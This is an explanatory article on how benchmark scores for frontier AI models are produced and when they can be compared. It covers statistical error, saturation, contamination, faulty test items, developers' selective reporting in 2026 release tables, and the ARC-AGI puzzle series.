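# Benchmarks of General Capability in Frontier AI Models and Whether Their Scores Can Be Compared

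## What a benchmark score is and when two scores can be compared

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, independent testers use them to rank models, and some governments now run their own test suites. Most of this attention goes to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability at the time. General capability is whatever makes a model do well across many different tasks. Testers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from scores. If one company's model scores 80% and a rival's scores 84%, the rival's model may be better, it may have been luckier with the questions, or the two companies may have run the test differently.

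### From a question to a percentage

GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, illustrates the process well because it is simple. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions in its parent benchmark, GPQA, so that a web search would not help much. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after spending more than half an hour online on average, while people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65%. The Diamond subset keeps 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

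Each question in a benchmark is called an item. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a commercial testing firm, reproduces one. It gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, and the model must pick which of four energy gaps is wide enough to tell the states apart. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model. It puts the item into a prompt, here with instructions to reason step by step and finish with a set phrase and a letter. On other tests the harness also supplies tools and memory and controls when the model stops. A grader then scores the model's reply. In this case the grader is a text pattern that matches the correct letter, in brackets, just after the word "answer". A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a reply that reasons correctly but ends "I'd go with C" scores 0 even if C is correct. Accuracy is the share of items that score 1.

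Almost every step in that process can differ between testers. The research group Epoch AI compared four public code libraries for running GPQA Diamond and found four different prompt wordings and default temperatures (a setting for how random the model's choice of words is) ranging from 0 to 1. When it varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though the test has so few questions that Epoch AI could not rule out chance. Scores also depended on which company hosted an open model, because some hosts returned errors or cut-off replies, and the experiment marked the errors as wrong answers. Testers also choose the reasoning effort, a setting such as low, high or max that controls how much a model may think before answering, and more thinking usually raises both the score and the cost. On tests where models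 use tools, the harness can change scores much more than any of these factors.

Models also give different answers to the same item on different tries, so testers often repeat the whole test. *GPQA Diamond*, a page by the model developer Liquid AI, specifies five attempts at each of the 198 items, or 990 replies in all. The published figure is pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt. Pass@k counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so it is more lenient. A model that guessed at random among four options would score about 25% on pass@1 and about 76% on pass@5.

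A model may score well on a benchmark because its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Bean, Kearns and colleagues argue in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They point to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where scores dropped significantly on a new set of similar questions. The drop suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, because scores would also drop if the new questions were harder.

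The usual defence is to keep the test items secret, to varying degrees. Anyone can read a public set, such as GPQA Diamond, while only the tester holds a private set. The tester does not publish a semi-private set, but its items have reached a few outside parties, typically because testing a company's model means sending the items to that company's servers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in July 2026, that keeps the test data out of developers' reach. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot read the items and catch errors in the answer key.

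### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose a model scores 80% on GPQA Diamond. Its 198 items are a sample from all the questions of that kind that the specialists might have written, and another 198 would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for how different. For items scored 0 or 1, with p the model's accuracy and n the number of items, the standard error is

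√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/198) ≈ 0.028,

or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 74% to 86%.

The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If both models score around 80% and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or just under 8 points. A smaller gap, such as the one between the 80% and 84% above, may be due to chance.

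Assuming independence is pessimistic, though, because it treats the two models as if they had taken different exams. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of one candidate who scores 50% on this year's exam and another who scores 60% on last year's, which may simply have been easier. That explanation is ruled out if both take the same exam. Two models tested on GPQA Diamond answer the same questions, and the same questions tend to be hard for both. A question-by-question comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question. Questions that both get right or both get wrong contribute a difference of zero, and the shared luck of an easy or hard selection largely cancels. In Miller's notation, this comparison subtracts twice the covariance of the two models' scores from the variance of the difference, which the independent calculation does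 not do.

Wang measured the effect on more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per item, the standard error of the paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single model's score. For the two models here, that means about 2.8 points instead of 4, so a gap of 5.6 points would be enough. The paired comparison requires item-by-item results, which a table of totals does not contain.

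Averaging over repeated attempts reduces the noise from a model's inconsistency on each item, but not the noise from which items happen to be on the benchmark. In a worked example with 198 items and assumed variances, Miller calculates that the smallest gap a paired test would detect four times out of five falls from 13.2 points with one attempt per item to 7.5 with ten. People have used this benchmark to rank models a point or two apart, a difference much smaller than either figure.

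Whether chance in the selection of questions matters depends on what the score is for. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that on GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can be reliably better on these 198 questions even if it is unclear which is better at graduate science questions in general. Most leaderboard readers want to know about generalized accuracy, but only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

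Another problem with GPQA Diamond by September 2026 was that the top scores were very close together. Vals AI ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so that gap is half a question (presumably a half is possible because Vals AI uses two versions of the prompt). The top 21 models were within 3.8 points of each other. If the scores are treated as independent, first and twenty-first place would have to be nearly 5 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap.

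The test is now saturated, meaning that top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If models bunch together at a low score, they meet only the first condition, which the paper treats as stagnation. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's standard error. Values near 1 mean the leaders are inseparable. Under this approach, nearly half of 60 text benchmarks were saturated.

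The index depends on a judgement call. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, which turns 198 into about 14 and increases the estimated error. Vals AI's top five scores then give an index of about 0.97, "very high" on the paper's scale, compared with about 0.64, or "moderate", if all 198 items are counted. Benchmarks rank in nearly the same order under both settings, so the index is more reliable for identifying which benchmarks are most saturated than for determining exactly when one has become saturated.

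### Whether the test measures what its name says

More items and more attempts make a score steadier, but they don't improve construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the example of a benchmark that measures accuracy at answering maths problems but is used to make a claim about "mathematical reasoning".

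The AIME is an American competition exam that testers have often given to models. Every answer is a whole number, and the grader checks only that number. On a problem about the largest possible size of some set, a model could get the right answer by working out the cases for 2, 3 and 4, spotting a pattern and extending it to the number in the question, without showing why the pattern should hold. A mathematician would give this solution little credit, but the benchmark gives it full marks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects to answer-only grading on these grounds, and cites early work in which models often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning. The exam's questions are also a narrow sample. Students take it without a calculator, so, as Bean and colleagues note, its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic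 easy. A score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles problems with awkward numbers.

A model with a high score may still be able to reason, but the score isn't enough to show it. A different test might be. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad that gives credit only for correct and relevant steps. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that since many benchmarks claim to measure mathematical reasoning, combining them should give a better estimate than any one. That works if their faults are unrelated, but if most of them check only the final number, the average will have the same fault. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

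### Three meanings of "comparable"

People who call two scores comparable may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

Comparing two scores assumes, at a minimum, that both models took the same test under the same conditions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, says that the grading should always match. Whether prompts and settings should match depends on the aim. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that suits one of them badly reveals little about that model, and it may be fairer to tune the prompt for each. So "the same conditions" can mean identical settings or equal effort to get the best out of each model, and the two approaches may produce different winners.

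A stronger claim is that scores from different tests can be placed on one scale. A model that scores 60% on a hard test may be more capable than one that scores 90% on an easy test, but we can't tell from the percentages alone. Comparing them requires a link between the tests, normally a group of models that took both. If all of these models do much worse on one test, that test is harder. A statistical method such as item response theory, which comes from educational testing, can then estimate the tests' difficulty and the models' ability together. If the tests don't draw on much the same ability, the common scale has no clear meaning, even if the calculation works.

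Raw percentages do not support the strongest claim, which is that equal gaps in score represent equal differences in ability. A rise from 50% to 55% may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 90% to 95%. Suppose model A solves 40 of 100 items and model B solves 60. If 50 easy items that both solve are added, the scores become 60% and 73%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13 although neither model has changed. Every benchmark involves similar choices about which items to include. NIST found GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions particularly hard for the 22 models it analysed, so a version with less chemistry would probably have produced different gaps between those models' scores.

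Model B stayed ahead of model A throughout. A ranking gives only this order, while a measured distance also shows how far apart the models are, in units that mean the same thing all along the scale. Rankings therefore survive many changes that alter distances, but not all. Adding 50 items that only A could solve would have put A in front. On Vals AI's table, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 95% and the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o has 50%. Chance cannot plausibly account for a gap that large, so the order on this test is secure, but the scores give no reason to think the newer model is nearly twice as capable.

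## What developers report when they release a model

When a developer releases a frontier model, it publishes a table of benchmark scores, usually with rivals' scores beside its own. A longer document, called a system card or model card, often gives more results. Some scores are self-reported, meaning the developer tested its own model. Others come from public leaderboards or from the developer's tests of competitors' models.

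One table can mix scores from all of these sources. According to its method notes for Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google (2026) took one set of results from the organisation that runs the test. For another test, it took an older Gemini model's score from a leaderboard and calculated Deep Think's score in-house. Google left out Claude Opus 4.6's scores on two science and maths olympiads because the model had returned empty replies, and GPT-5.2's score on a programming contest site because of repeated timeouts.

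### The autumn 2026 releases side by side

Three American developers released new flagship models within three weeks of each other: Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Their results cover several types of task:

- **Expert knowledge:** GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam ask hard academic questions.
- **Mathematics:** FrontierMath Tier 4 sets research-level problems.
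- **Coding:** DeepSWE and FrontierSWE set long software engineering jobs, and Terminal-Bench sets tasks that a model carries out by typing commands.
- **Science:** Terminal-Bench-Science asks a model to plan an investigation, run it in a terminal and check its own work.
- **Computer use:** OSWorld asks a model to operate ordinary desktop programs.
- **Office work:** AutomationBench covers business workflows, and Agents' Last Exam sets professional assignments with several steps.
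- **Images:** BenchCAD shows a model pictures of a designed object and asks for the program that would draw it.

Few of these tests have published scores for all three companies' models. The table below lists four that do. For OpenAI, it uses the September model, GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Anthropic published its comparison.

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Who published the figures |
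|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% | Anthropic |
| AutomationBench | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% | Anthropic |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67.6% | 57.9% | 64% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Artificial Analysis, one each |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's own table, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The last row combines figures from three publishers. Anthropic's figure appears in a list of results compiled by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's. Carbon's comes from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company that ran the model inside Google's own coding harness. Because the last row has three testers and no common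 harness, it is weak evidence of which model is best.

The results that the companies chose to promote overlap even less. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) covers six benchmarks, most of them about office and legal work. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* covers four from Google's launch of Carbon, none of which are among those six. Three are about finding, exploiting and fixing security flaws, and one is about handling very long texts.

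Chinese developers publish tables that are just as long. Moonshot listed 43 benchmark rows for Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen team listed 40 for Qwen3.5, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. Artificial Analysis compares Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro with the American models on tests it ran itself.

### Different settings under one name

Testers may run the same benchmark differently for different models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI compared Astra at "xhigh" reasoning effort with Fable at maximum. Fable's score also covered only 113 of the 122 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used.

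The missing tasks probably don't explain the lead. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead would disappear on the 113 tasks that both scores cover only if it averaged 69 points more on the other nine than on the whole benchmark (5.5 × 113/9 ≈ 69). The cost comparison is more doubtful, because maximum effort is the most expensive way to run Fable and a cheaper setting might have scored only a few points lower. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 scores 65 at maximum effort and 62 at high effort on Artificial Analysis's composite index.

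Web research scores have a similar problem. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled scores on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% working alone and 88.5% when several copies worked together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%. Claude is about level with GPT-5.5 or about four points ahead, depending on which Claude score is used.

The scoring rule can change a score more than any of this. Fable 5.2 scores 89% on OSWorld 2.1 if partly finished tasks earn partial credit and 55% if they don't.

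Some benchmarks also score repeated attempts much more strictly than pass@5. AA-AnalystAgent, which asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, uses pass^5, which gives credit only if all five attempts succeed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 80 questions, so the 62.5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra means the model answered 50 questions correctly on all five attempts. If the model had the same chance of success on every question, that chance would be the fifth root of 0.625, or about 91%. A reader who mistook 62.5% for single-attempt accuracy could therefore underestimate the model by almost 30 points.

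Benchmarks also change while keeping their names. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A reader who overlooked the version numbers might think OpenAI's models had got worse.

BenchCAD scores are harder to compare. According to a blog post by the software company Vellum on the GPT-6 Astra launch, OpenAI reported a score of 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and warned that the Claude runs used modified settings. Anthropic reports that its best earlier model scored 65% with tools and 49% without on BenchCAD 2.1. The benchmark version, the settings or both could account for the difference.

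Safeguards are another setting, and they matter most for security and biology. Google ran its three security tests on Carbon with the safety guardrails off, according to Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026). This is reasonable for finding out what the model can do, but the public won't get that version. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has strong safeguards, and as Mythos, which has lighter ones and is available only to approved organisations. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* attributes Anthropic's 89.6% on rediscovering known software flaws to Mythos, so the score doesn't predict what a Fable user would see.

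### A mostly empty record

A reader could avoid these mismatches by ignoring the release tables and looking up every model's score on every benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, two Microsoft researchers, tried to compile those scores in May 2026. They started with a few well-known models, collected the scores in their official documents, added any other models those documents mentioned, and repeated the process until they found no new models. They then filled gaps with scores from six leaderboards.

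The resulting grid covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks. Only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) had a score, an average of about 24 benchmarks per model. If each model's 24 benchmarks were chosen at random, two models would share fewer than two on average. The real overlap is larger because developers favour the same popular tests, but this also means that the scores are concentrated in those tests and the rest of the grid is almost empty.

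Removing models and benchmarks with few scores still leaves most of the table empty. The researchers analysed a version that keeps only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This version has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. A much stricter filter left only 41 models and 69 benchmarks, and more than half of the cells were still empty. The gaps may matter less than they seem to, because the researchers could predict most scores fairly well from two numbers per model.

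The scores in the filled cells were also measured under different settings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recorded these settings where they could, including reasoning effort, harness, tools and prompt style. They warn that the same model's score can vary by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and that changing the harness can move a score by more than 5 points. They accepted the mixture because requiring the same settings for every score would have left too few.

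Every Eval Ever, a project by Batzner and colleagues, combines a public collection of benchmark results with a standard format for recording them. A release table typically gives a model's name, a benchmark's name and a percentage. The format also has fields for who ran the test, whether they were the model's developer, what software and settings they used, and how they calculated the score. It can store the result on each item too, which makes it possible to compare two models question by question. With such records, a reader could discard every pair of scores with mismatched settings. However, the records can't include tests that nobody has run or settings that a developer never disclosed.

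### Inflated scores and favourable choices

Developers have an interest in high scores, and a release table can make a model look better than it is in two ways. Its scores may be inflated, meaning that other people can't reproduce them under the same conditions, or the developer may report accurate scores but pick the tests, settings or rivals that suit its model.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that developers' scores may be higher than independent ones. Some of the difference could come from honest choices. A developer might gain a few points by tuning the prompt for its own model, as Epoch AI's experiment on GPQA Diamond suggested.

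Terminal-Bench-Science offers a small check on developers' reported scores, because more than one organisation has published a score for the same model. OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra on what The Next Web calls a science workflow benchmark. This is almost certainly Terminal-Bench-Science, because the 22.4% that OpenAI reported for its previous model matches Anthropic's figure for that model on Terminal-Bench-Science. Anthropic later listed GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, which is 3.5 points above OpenAI's own figure. Vellum reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on this test, so chance could easily explain the difference.

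OpenAI then announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had set a record on the test by scoring 9 points more than GPT-6 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Nine points above 64.6% would be 73.6%, a point below Fable 5.2's score, while nine points above 68.1% would be 77.1%, a record. OpenAI was therefore presumably using a baseline close to Anthropic's figure by then. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science, based on outside testing, which supports OpenAI's claim.

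Outside tests sometimes rank models differently from a developer's table. Anthropic's table puts GPT-6 Astra 3.3 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on this test, while Artificial Analysis had ranked Carbon first in October. The standard errors are around 4 points, so neither ranking of the two is secure. None of these comparisons suggests that a developer inflated its own score, but a handful of results on one benchmark can't show how common inflation is.

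A developer's score can also differ from an outsider's for an innocent reason, such as a model's safeguards. When outside testers tried Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked some questions or passed them to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports a GPQA Diamond score of 93.18% or 55.56%, depending on how those questions were treated. The difference is about 75 of the 198 questions. The lower score describes the product with its safeguards and is a poor measure of how much science the underlying model knows.

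The evidence of favourable selection is stronger. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 included several results that were missing from the company's main charts, and Mowshowitz observes that many of them showed little improvement. Fable 5.2 scored 85.6% on ProgramBench, below the 91.2% of Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5. On PhysicianBench it fell from 68% to 64%, which Anthropic attributed to noise. Anthropic did disclose these results, and its main table shows Carbon beating Fable on AutomationBench. Still, the charts alone give a more favourable picture than the full card.

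Choosing what to compare a new model with can make it look better just as effectively as choosing the tests. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz accuses Google of changing which older Gemini models and which measures it used in its safety report on Argon, Carbon's predecessor, so that Argon always came out ahead. Developers also promote their own tests, such as OpenAI's GDPval v2 and LifeVal and Anthropic's test of rediscovering software flaws. Outsiders cannot check the scores on these tests unless the developer releases the test items.

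A developer can make its model look better than an equally capable one by choosing which results to report. Suppose it runs both models on 40 benchmarks, and the gap on each benchmark has a standard error of 4 points. By chance, the developer's model will score higher on about half of them. If the announcement includes only the ten benchmarks where that model leads by the most, its average lead will be about 5 points, even though every number reported is correct.

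Real models have different strengths, so the choice of benchmark can change which one ranks higher. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that uses a chess-style rating, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 1678 and Gemini 4 Carbon 1609. On the same company's general index, Kimi scored 46 and Carbon 59. Moonshot and Google could therefore each publish an accurate chart that shows its own model ahead.

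### Why developers stop using a test

Developers also change which tests they report over time, often for good reasons. The most familiar reason is saturation. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which leaves later models almost no room to improve. Two of the best-known benchmarks also had faults that made their scores hard to trust.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions released in 2025. Its makers wanted questions that AI couldn't answer, so they tried each one on leading models and kept those that the models got wrong. This made the exam hard, but it also let in mistakes. If a question's writer had the wrong answer, a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong, and the question would be kept. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry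 and biology questions. A review commissioned by the exam's makers put the figure at about 18%.

Such errors do more damage as models improve. Imagine an exam on which 10% of the official answers are wrong, and assume that no model ever matches a wrong one. A model that scores 20% loses 80 points, and bad answers account for an eighth of the loss. At 64.5%, they account for more than a quarter. R&D World's June table has scores at about that level:

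| Humanity's Last Exam | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |

Tools also change the comparison. With them, Mythos 5's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 17.6 points to 12.3, and its lead over Mythos Preview disappears. A model with web search might also find the answers, because the questions and answers are online. In its own runs with search, Google blocked sites that might contain them, such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A developer that blocked fewer sites might get a higher score.

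Refusals are a newer difficulty. Fable 5 refused to answer 9% of the exam's questions, according to The Batch. If those questions were as hard as the rest and the refusals counted as wrong answers, a model that would otherwise score 59% would score about 54%, below Mythos Preview.

Testers have responded to the exam's problems by using only part of it. Artificial Analysis now uses a subset called HLE-Diamond, on which Carbon ranked first in October and Fable 5.2 in November. Scores on the subset can't be compared with the percentages above because the set of questions is different.

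SWE-bench Verified was the standard coding test for longer. It consists of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source Python software. The model must change the code to fix each one, and the grader runs tests based on the human programmers' fix. The problems and fixes were public online for years, so they were likely to end up in training data.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The company had examined 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because one of its models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

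Together, the two faults make the highest scores look suspicious. By OpenAI's count, the tests for at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, can reject a correct solution. A model that solved every problem properly but couldn't guess the unstated details might therefore be expected to score about 84%. In June, R&D World listed Mythos 5 at 95.5%, so it failed only 22 or 23 problems and must have passed about 60 of the faulty ones. It might have memorized the original fixes, or it might write code enough like the original programmers' to pass the tests without having seen the answers. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and scores on this benchmark also depend on the harness.

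Anthropic kept reporting the test after OpenAI stopped, so GPT-5.5 has no entry in that row of R&D World's table. Both companies published scores for SWE-bench Pro, on which Mythos 5 got 80.3%, Opus 4.8 got 69.2% and GPT-5.5 got 58.6%. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 was also wider on this newer test, at 11.1 points compared with 6.9 on the older one. By November Anthropic was promoting results on FrontierSWE v2 and FrontierCode 2.0, where Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and 49.1%. Those scores can't be compared directly with Mythos 5's 80.3% in June. Measuring the progress in between would require running Mythos 5 on the newer tests.

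## The three ARC-AGI tests of learning unfamiliar rules

Developers dropped SWE-bench Verified partly because models could recall its answers. ARC-AGI is a series of three benchmarks designed to make such recall nearly useless. Each item is a small puzzle or game with its own rule, which the test-taker must work out on the spot. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and an annual competition.

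### From a definition of intelligence to a puzzle

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or by programming in the answers. A chess program may beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how much the test differed from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

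The departure of the test from the practice has a formula, which Chollet calls generalization difficulty:

GD = H(S | P) / H(S)

Here S is the shortest program that passes the test, P is the shortest program that solves the practice material perfectly, and H(S) is the length of S. H(S | P) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S given P. The difficulty is 0 if P already passes the test and 1 if P doesn't help. This definition is more useful for thinking about difficulty than for measuring it, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Chollet admitted that the ARC puzzles came without measured difficulties.

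The definition restricts what a good test can contain. The items have to be new to the developer as well as the AI, since otherwise the developer could work out how to solve them and build that into the AI. They should also depend only on knowledge that every test-taker has. Chollet took his list of such knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology which holds that people are born with basic notions of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and geometry. This rules out words, arrows and pictures of cats, so the puzzles use coloured grids.

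*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) uses a very simple task as an illustration. Its grids have three rows and three columns. Every input row has one grey cell, and every output row is a single colour. The position of the grey cell determines the colour: left gives red, middle gives yellow and right gives green. Suppose that in the first demonstration the grey cells are on the right, in the middle and on the left, from top to bottom, so the output rows are green, yellow and red. That demonstration alone would also fit a rule that the top row is always green. The second demonstration rules this out, because its top row has the grey cell on the left and turns red. The test-taker then gets a new input with grey cells on the left, on the left and in the middle, and has to produce rows of red, red and yellow. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

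Other rules can fit the same demonstrations, so the test-taker also has to guess which one the designer intended. People usually find this easy, at least on puzzles like this one.

### ARC-AGI-1

The original set had 1,000 puzzles, of which Chollet kept 200 private. The puzzles averaged 3.3 demonstrations each, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Chollet allowed three attempts per test grid, and the usual limit is now two.

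Human testing was limited at first, with each puzzle solved by at least one of three high-IQ people. Later, two people tried the 100 private puzzles used in competitions and scored 97% and 98%. The leaderboard listed 98% as the human score. Ordinary people score lower. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the harder public evaluation puzzles.

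AI scores rose slowly and then very fast. The winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the private puzzles with brute-force search, which tries huge numbers of combinations of simple operations until one fits the demonstrations. Over the next few years developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score was still only about 34% in early 2024. The 2024 competition winner reached 53.5% with a system that adapted itself to each puzzle before answering. Soon afterwards a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000.

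That last price is uncertain, because *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts o3's cost at $4,500 per puzzle. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 96% at $7.17 per puzzle, far less than either figure for o3.

The test itself also had weaknesses. Chollet and colleagues report that the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute force, so computing power alone might have been enough for nearly half the test. The competitions had also reused the same 100 private puzzles for four years and given entrants roughly 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals very little about the hidden puzzles, but entrants who keep whichever changes raise their scores will gradually fit their systems to those 100 puzzles.

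### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format but made the puzzles harder. Many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles had one rule, such as "objects fall down". An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle might require the test-taker to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the one before, or the rule changes with the context. Some use symbols whose meaning comes from the demonstrations. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that AI systems struggled with these, checking the symbols for symmetry and trying to mirror them but not treating them as having meaning.

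For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation tested 407 people in person. It paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle they solved. It kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is based on this rule, and doesn't mean that any one person solved every puzzle.

Across all the puzzles that passed, people succeeded on 66% of the test grids they attempted. The semi-private puzzles, which the Foundation uses to score AI models, seem to have been harder. A mean of about 4.8 people solved each one, so by the forum post's estimate, the average tester would have scored 53% or less. Testers may have been capable of more, since they had a fixed time and earned $5 per solved puzzle, which rewarded skipping the hard ones.

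| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 (cost per puzzle) | ARC-AGI-2 (cost per puzzle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | o3 preview | 88% ($20,000) | not yet released |
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | 3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% ($11.64) | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% ($7.17) | 84.6% ($13.62) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Chollet and colleagues and from Vahdati and colleagues, who also supply the February row. The July scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC-AGI-2 went from nearly impossible to nearly saturated in about 14 months, whereas ARC-AGI-1 took more than five years to reach a similar point. Models passed the average tester's score early in that rise, and did so cheaply. A standard GPT-5.2 at its highest effort scored 52.9% for $1.90 per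 puzzle.

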